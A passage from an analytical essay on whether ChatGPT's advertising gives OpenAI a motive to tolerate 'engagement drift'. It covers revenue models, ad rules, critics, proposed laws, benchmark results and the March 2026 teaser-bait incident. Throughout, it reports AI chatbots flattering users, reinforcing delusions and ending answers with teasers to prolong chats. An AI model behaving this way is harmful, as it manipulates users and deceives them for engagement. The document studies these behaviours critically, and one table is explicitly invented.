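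For ordinary users, the exclusion reduces the incentive but doesn't remove it, because someone who confides in ChatGPT about loneliness may later ask it about headphones and see ads. Suppose all the extra messages caused by drift came in conversations without ads, while the same person's other conversations still had ads. In the $100 billion scenario, the extra messages would then cost the provider 0.7 cents a month instead of earning 12 cents. The provider would still gain 16 cents from retention, so its total gain would fall from 28 cents to about 15.

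OpenAI can also remove the ad and leave the conversation as it is, which satisfies the advertiser but leaves the lonely user with the same answers. And much harmful flattery happens in conversations that seem suitable for ads, such as one in which ChatGPT praises a weak business plan.

The rules could still be useful for finding drift. To keep ads out of conversations that show emotional dependence, OpenAI needs software that recognizes it. The company could count how many conversations this software excludes before and after each update, and a sudden rise would be an early warning. OpenAI could also no longer plausibly argue that dependence was too hard to measure.

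Advertisers have limited means of checking how well the rules work. *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026) explains that OpenAI's system writes the queries that it matches to ads, and that advertisers can't see them. This protects users' privacy, but it also means that a company can't tell whether its ad ran beneath sound advice or flattery. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that some advertisers can now list phrases they want to avoid, and that OpenAI is developing trials with DoubleVerify and IAS, two firms that check where ads appear. These checks are for suitability to a brand, so a calm, friendly answer could pass them even if it were badly mistaken.

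Some of the rules have also loosened as the business has grown. In April, two months into the test, OpenAI stopped automatically excluding conversations about medical, legal and financial advice from ads, though sensitive personal situations remained off limits. OpenAI had described the original limits as applying during the test, so it didn't break a permanent promise. But advertisers' caution evidently doesn't keep ads out of conversations where bad advice can do harm.

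### Paying customers and the shared model

OpenAI's other customers are a stronger restraint for now, because they bring in much more money. With ads at $3 billion a year and total revenue at about $50 billion, other revenue is about $47 billion. If drift raised ad revenue by 3%, OpenAI would gain $90 million a year. Losing just 0.2% of its other revenue to the same drift would cancel that gain.

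This restraint weakens as ad revenue grows. If ads earned OpenAI $100 billion a year and its other revenue doubled to $94 billion, drift that raised ad revenue by 3% would bring in $3 billion. It would lose the company money overall only if it reduced other revenue by more than 3%.

The restraint comes mainly from businesses, because individual subscribers may like flattery as much as free users do. It protects free users only while OpenAI gives everyone a similar model and system prompt.

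### Scrutiny and legal risk

Public ridicule helped end the April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days. Ads attract further attention from reporters, academics and competitors, but much of it goes to the ads themselves, so advertising increases scrutiny of the company more than scrutiny of drift. A reporter can photograph an ad in a minute, and Friedler and colleagues could count thousands of them with simulated accounts. To show that a chatbot has become slightly more agreeable over six months, someone must have saved its earlier answers to the same questions.

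Legal risk exists under any funding model, but ads may add to it in two ways. If a provider earns money from longer or more frequent use, a plaintiff can argue that it had a motive to leave a harmful feature in place. A public promise can also create liability, since American consumer-protection law prohibits companies from deceiving customers. A narrow promise is safer for the company. For example, OpenAI could defend the statement that it doesn't optimize for time spent even if it had set targets for daily users.

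Meta's $17 billion settlement with 47 states equals about 30 months of the extra $560 million a month that drift could bring in under the $100 billion scenario. If a provider saw a one-in-ten chance of a settlement that large, the expected cost would equal three months of the gain, and the provider might not have to pay until years later, under different managers. At late-2026 ad rates, by contrast, drift among free users earns so little that even a small legal risk would outweigh it.

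### The critics' case

The software developer Manton Reece doubted OpenAI's time-spent pledge the day the company made it. In a blog post quoting the pledge, *Ads are coming to ChatGPT*, Reece (2026) argued that a company that makes money from ads will find it hard not to optimize for more of them. He hoped that ads would stay small compared with subscriptions.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 as its ad test began. In an essay for The New York Times, she wrote that she didn't consider advertising immoral and knew that AI was expensive to run. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but feared that later ones would not, because the company was building a business with strong incentives to override its own rules. She compared OpenAI with Facebook, which once promised users control over their data and a vote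 on its policies but later backed away from those promises. She also pointed to reports that OpenAI was already trying to increase its daily users, probably by making its models more flattering.

OpenAI responds that it wrote its principles before it sold any ads, so it can build the business around them. Simo also wrote that the company's long-term focus was on products that people and businesses would pay for. Both are reasons to expect more restraint than Facebook showed. However, both statements describe the company's intentions when ads earned nothing, and Hitzig's argument is about what happens after ads earn a lot. Her point about daily users supports that argument less strongly, because OpenAI was pursuing daily users before it had ads. This also shows that promises about ads alone won't remove the pressure.

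Hitzig proposed three alternatives to relying on the company's word, and they would affect drift differently.

*Cross-subsidies* would have businesses that profit from AI help pay for everyone else's access, much as telephone companies in the United States contribute to a fund for universal service. A surcharge of about 6% on OpenAI's other revenue would replace its ad revenue at the rate after Cyber Monday. That would remove the extra incentive from advertising, but not the reason to keep subscribers attached. If only one provider charged it, that provider might lose customers to cheaper competitors. A surcharge also could not realistically replace $100 billion in ad revenue.

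Binding independent oversight would let OpenAI keep ads but give outsiders real power over how it uses people's conversations for advertising. This could address drift only if the overseers could also examine changes to the model. A board that supervised only personal data might never learn that ChatGPT had become more flattering.

*Data trusts or cooperatives* would hold users' data under a legal duty to act in the users' interests. They would mainly protect privacy, since a chatbot can flatter users without any stored data about them. They might help a little where flattery depends on such data.

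*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the center on human rights at NYU's Stern business school, proposes regular independent audits of AI advertising systems and strict separation between the staff who optimize ads and those who align the model. Separate staff would help stop ad targets from entering the model's training. But somebody senior still has to approve each update, and that person will usually know how well the ads are performing. An audit of the ad system would also miss drift unless the auditors tested the chatbot's answers before and after updates.

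### Proposed laws

Lawmakers have proposed regulating some engagement features directly. This has an advantage over rules about ads because it also covers companion apps and other chatbots funded by subscriptions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in American states this year.

Senator Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would require AI companies to follow special privacy rules for children and adopt "safe design features". It was one of four bills before the Senate Commerce Committee in the first week of August, according to *The Youth AI Privacy Act’s Privacy Paradox* (Daly, 2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots that Wednesday, so Markey's bill was probably among them. The bills still needed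 full Senate approval. The House had already passed its own package, which several senators called "toothless".

A second bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, comes from Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) reports that Curtis introduced it in June to keep chatbots from fostering unhealthy emotional dependence in children. The bill is more closely related to engagement drift than most advertising rules are.

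Both kinds of bill have critics. Daly, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects that Markey's bill would make companies collect more data. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns that many bills copy measures that failed on social media, such as age verification and blanket bans, and that differing state laws would be hard to comply with. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

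These federal bills would also do little to reduce the incentive that ads create, because they protect children and OpenAI shows ads only to adults. A provider could comply by changing how its chatbot responds to teenagers, while still giving the adults who see ads the more flattering version.

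## What has been observed since ChatGPT began showing ads

There is very little direct evidence of how ads have affected engagement drift in ChatGPT. OpenAI says ads have not affected users' trust or how they use the app, but it has published no figures. Independent tests don't show its models becoming more agreeable, though few cover what free users see. The clearest incident came in March 2026, when ChatGPT began ending answers with teasers that invited another question. OpenAI corrected this quickly, and no published evidence shows that ads caused it.

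### OpenAI's own measurements

On March 26, 2026, about six weeks after ads began, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said few people were dismissing the ads. It gave these results as a reason to expand beyond the United States. In June the company told reporters at the Cannes advertising festival that ads had not measurably changed how people use the app and that the share of people dismissing an ad had halved since launch (Crozer, 2026, *OpenAI Wants You to Treat ChatGPT as an Ad Channel*). On August 31 OpenAI wrote that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience "have remained strong".

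OpenAI didn't explain what these measures were or say whether it had compared people who saw ads with similar people who didn't. None of the three statements mentions sycophancy. The August wording is weaker than the March wording, since a measure can fall somewhat and still be strong. OpenAI was addressing advertisers, who want to hear that users don't mind ads.

Even if the statements are accurate, they describe how users respond to ads, while the argument about drift concerns how OpenAI responds to a flattering model. If the company compared users with and without ads in the same month, both groups were probably talking to the same model. An update that made the model more flattering would have increased use in both groups, and the comparison would still show that ads had no effect. A survey of trust could also miss the problem, since flattery can increase trust.

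Judging by the June statement, ads did not drive many people away in the first four months, when they were still rare and mostly limited to the United States. If they had, OpenAI would have had a new reason to win those users back, perhaps with a more agreeable chatbot.

### Independent tests of the models

*EUDAIMONIA* is the best independent comparison that covers the periods before and after ads began. It scores 26 models from six companies on behavior such as flattery, deferring to mistaken users and needlessly prolonging a chat. It uses 969 opening messages, based on real conversations with ChatGPT, and checks each reply for the kinds of bad behavior that the message tends to provoke. A model's violation rate is the share of these 3,147 checks that it fails.

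| Models | Ads in the chatbot | Change in violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | Since February 2026 | 27.2% for GPT-5.5 in April, and lower for GPT-6 Astra in September |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus | None | From 30.8% in February to 28.6% in September |
| xAI's Grok | No documented ad product as of May | From 67.3% to 13.8% over 19 months, ending in September |
| Google's Gemini | None in the Gemini app as of May | Rose and fell between releases |

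OpenAI's models improved while ChatGPT's ad business was growing, and Claude, which has no ads, hardly changed. One would expect the opposite if ads had quickly made OpenAI careless about drift. But this isn't strong evidence that ads are harmless, since OpenAI might have improved its models even faster without ads.

The benchmark also penalizes behavior other than engagement drift, such as claiming human experiences or failing to say that the model is an AI, so the overall rate could fall while flattery remained common. Flattery appeared in 54% of the checks for it across all 26 models. These rates don't estimate everyday behavior, because the researchers selected messages that had already led older models to fail.

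GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7 came out after the researchers published the opening messages, so their developers could have trained on them. But the two models also had the lowest violation rates on longer conversations that the researchers kept private, which suggests the improvement is real.

Sycophancy in Google's models has risen and fallen without ads in the chatbot. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. The rise from 2.0 to 2.5 was statistically clear but small. If the same changes had occurred in ChatGPT during 2026, many people would have attributed the rise to ads.

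Other research leaves the question open. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant rise in sycophancy across models since 2024, but they ran their tests only a month after ads began. Communicate Online reports that researchers who created 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts found ads clearly separate from the chatbot's answers, but they were studying who sees ads, not whether the answers had become more agreeable.

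In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to paying customers, but not on the free or Go plans, which are the two with ads. A good score for OpenAI's newest model may therefore be weak evidence of how the chatbot behaves for people who see ads.

### Why developer-interface tests can mislead

Researchers usually test a model through its developer interface, or API, which lets their software send it thousands of messages. ChatGPT's users use the model through an app that adds a system prompt, safety filters and often memory.

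In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They wrote 14 opening messages, most about conspiracy theories or signs of mania or psychosis, and had a separate language model play the user for 20 turns. They ran the conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both through the developer interface and on the ChatGPT website, where research assistants copied each message by hand. Two people graded every reply for bad behavior, such as sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, and good behavior, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

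GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behavior through the developer interface as on the website. It suggested outside help 40 times as often on the website. GPT-5 showed more bad behavior on the website, but the difference was smaller. Testing only through the developer interface would therefore have exaggerated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Even on the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behavior as GPT-5.

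Results from the developer interface are not stable either. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports that GPT-5's behavior there reversed between August and October 2025, although the researchers requested the same model name. Someone who tested the model once before ads began and once afterwards could therefore find a change unrelated to ads.

The audit covers only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and the two graders agreed only moderately. It also used paid Plus accounts and temporary chats, which excluded memory. To find out whether ads matter, researchers would need to repeat such tests on free accounts, which show ads, with memory turned on.

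*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports how models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google responded to pseudoscience in tests on February 14 and 15, less than a week after ads began. Some models were tested through both the developer interface and the web. The web results could serve as a baseline, since repeating those tests now would show how each company's chatbot has changed.

### The teasers of March 2026

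On March 7, 2026, ChatGPT users on Reddit compared answers that ended with hints about something left out. In one example from MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait*, a user asked about a wolf cut (a shaggy haircut), and ChatGPT ended its answer by warning about "one very specific mistake" that stylists make, without naming it. In other answers, it offered to reveal a "life changing hack" or a method that fashion photographers use. Some users complained that when they asked for the promised information, ChatGPT never gave it or had nothing to give.

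If these teasers kept people chatting, they fit the definition of engagement drift, because a chatbot could mention a common mistake instead of hinting at it. Their effect on how long ChatGPT's users stayed is unknown.

Nine days after the Reddit discussion, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that "reduces teaser-style phrasing". The company didn't say what had caused the teasers, when it had first noticed them or how the update affected use.

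A researcher who was about to join Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, looked into the cause in *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*. The researcher asked several GPT-5 models how to rake a yard, a question that often produced teasers on the ChatGPT website. Without a system prompt, none of 450 answers contained a teaser. Neither did any of 864 answers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models to a broader set of questions.

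The teasers were still appearing on the website on March 16 but had gone by the researcher's next test on March 17. They also seemed to have started in several models at once. This suggests that OpenAI changed the system prompt, whether or not it intended to produce teasers, and then changed it back. The evidence is indirect because the researcher couldn't see the system prompt and relied partly on social media posts for the timing. But it illustrates the problem with testing through the developer interface, where more than 1,300 answers contained none of the teasers that users were complaining about.

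The same test counted ordinary offers to do more, such as proposing a related task after answering.

| Model, without a system prompt | Answers with an offer to do more |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 19.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.3% |

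GPT-5.3 Chat made such offers about as often as the Claude models did, so the presence of ads in the product doesn't explain the pattern well. OpenAI's two small models made far more. One of these, GPT-5.4 mini, became available on the free and Go plans two days after OpenAI announced the teaser correction. Some of its offers were surely useful, and the samples for individual models were small, with only 33 answers from Claude Opus 4.6.

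### Why the timing doesn't show that ads caused the teasers

The teasers appeared within a month of the first ads, and MediaCat UK pointed out that ChatGPT would be more attractive to advertisers if people returned more often. It also suggested that the teasers might have emerged from testing, if more people asked follow-up questions when they saw one. OpenAI didn't respond to the publication's request for comment.

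OpenAI also changed its models several times in those weeks. It updated GPT-5.2 Instant on February 10 and retired GPT-4o three days later. On March 3 it released GPT-5.3 Instant, an update to ChatGPT's most-used model. The update was meant to improve tone and "conversational flow" in response to user feedback, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026). GPT-5.4 Thinking followed on March 5, two days before the Reddit discussion. Any of these changes, or an edit to the system prompt made alongside them, could have introduced the teasers.

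The affected model, GPT-5.3 Instant, also went to subscribers without ads and to people in countries where ads had not yet started. APH Networks' *ChatGPT just got a little less chatty* notes that OpenAI released it to all users, including free ones.

ChatGPT also asked persistent follow-up questions before it had ads. In a March 2026 column reposted on longform.social, the columnist complained about its earlier habit of ending answers with "Would you like me to…" and blamed subscriptions, reasoning that people who chat more are more likely to renew.

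The teasers also would not have earned OpenAI much at the time. ChatGPT's ad revenue reached an annual rate of $100 million only in late March. With 800 million weekly users who each sent 1,300 messages a year, that is about 0.01 cents per message. If only a tenth of the messages came from people who could see ads, each of those messages earned about 0.1 cents, half the serving cost assumed in the worked example. An extra message would have lost money unless it also made people more likely to stay. OpenAI could still have been thinking about future revenue, but a subscription company that wanted to keep its customers would have had a similar reason to use teasers.

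The speed of the correction doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI took nine days from the Reddit discussion to correct the teasers. Before it introduced ads, it took four days to replace the flattering update of April 2025 and 25 days to fix the shortened reasoning time of January 2026. The teasers were also conspicuous and easy to mock, and removing them may have required editing only a few lines. Slow correction would be more likely for subtle flattery that keeps users coming back.

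Since ads began, OpenAI has announced other changes that should shorten conversations or reduce agreement. In May it updated GPT-5.5 Instant to give fewer overly long answers. In August it revised its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, to clarify how they should handle false premises. Both changes count against the idea that OpenAI stopped caring about drift once it had ads. But companies have more reason to announce improvements than to disclose that they have postponed them.

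### How to isolate the effect of ads

Ads reached different countries at different times, which seems to offer a natural experiment. Researchers could measure how ChatGPT's behavior changed in Canada after ads arrived there in April 2026, then subtract the change over the same months in Germany, where ads arrived in late August. This would remove the effects of anything that influenced both countries equally, such as a new model.

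Comparing ChatGPT users in Canada and Germany could miss the effect of ads if both countries use the same model. If ad revenue made OpenAI slower to correct a flattering model, flattery would increase in both countries at once, and the difference between them would be zero even if ads were entirely responsible. The comparison would work only for features that OpenAI sets separately by country, such as a local system prompt.

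Experiments within a country also can't show how the prospect of ad revenue affects an executive who has to approve a correction, because the same executive decides for every area. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* reports that the company is exploring experiments that compare geographic areas to measure whether ads lead to extra sales. OpenAI could use the same design to study its users, by showing no ads in some randomly chosen areas and comparing people's trust and use. The results would be much better evidence of how people respond to ads than the company's statements so far.

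Comparing plans is more promising where OpenAI gives them different models or instructions. Researchers could ask the same personal questions every week on free, Go and Plus accounts, and record how long problems such as flattery last on each plan. If flattery regularly disappeared from Plus weeks before the free version, ads could be the reason, but so could OpenAI giving paying customers better models first, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol. A closer comparison would be between the free version with ads and the one without, which some users can choose in exchange for fewer messages. But the people who choose it may differ from those who keep the ads, so researchers would need identical test accounts.

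Comparisons between companies are even harder to interpret. Claude has no ads, but Anthropic also has more business customers and a different history of safety research. Grok's violation rate fell by more than 50 percentage points without a documented ad product, while Claude Opus's barely moved, so something other than ads has a large effect.

The most telling evidence would be a provider's own records of when employees found each case of drift, how much they expected the correction to reduce use, and when they fully corrected it. The most useful cases would be corrections that shorten conversations without causing anyone to leave, because only a provider that earns something from each message has a financial reason to delay them.

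Suppose a provider's records gave these typical delays. The numbers are invented.

| Expected effect of the correction | Delay before ads | Delay after ads | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on use | 10 days | 12 days | +2 days |
| Shorter chats, but no extra cancellations | 12 days | 40 days | +28 days |

The first row shows how much slower the provider became at corrections in general, perhaps because its engineers were busier. Subtracting that slowdown leaves 26 days of extra delay for corrections that would reduce the number of messages it receives. If both delays had grown by 28 days, the difference would be zero, and overworked engineers would be a better explanation than ads.

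A result of 26 days would still not be conclusive. The later problems might have been harder to fix, and investors who judge a company by how much people use its product could create the same pressure as advertisers. The provider would also have to include problems it never corrected, because leaving them out would make it look faster at correcting problems than it was. Drift that nobody looked for would not appear in the records.

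OpenAI could publish such a record, or give it to an independent auditor, without revealing how its models work. Otherwise the evidence may become public only through lawsuits, as Google's 2019 emails did.
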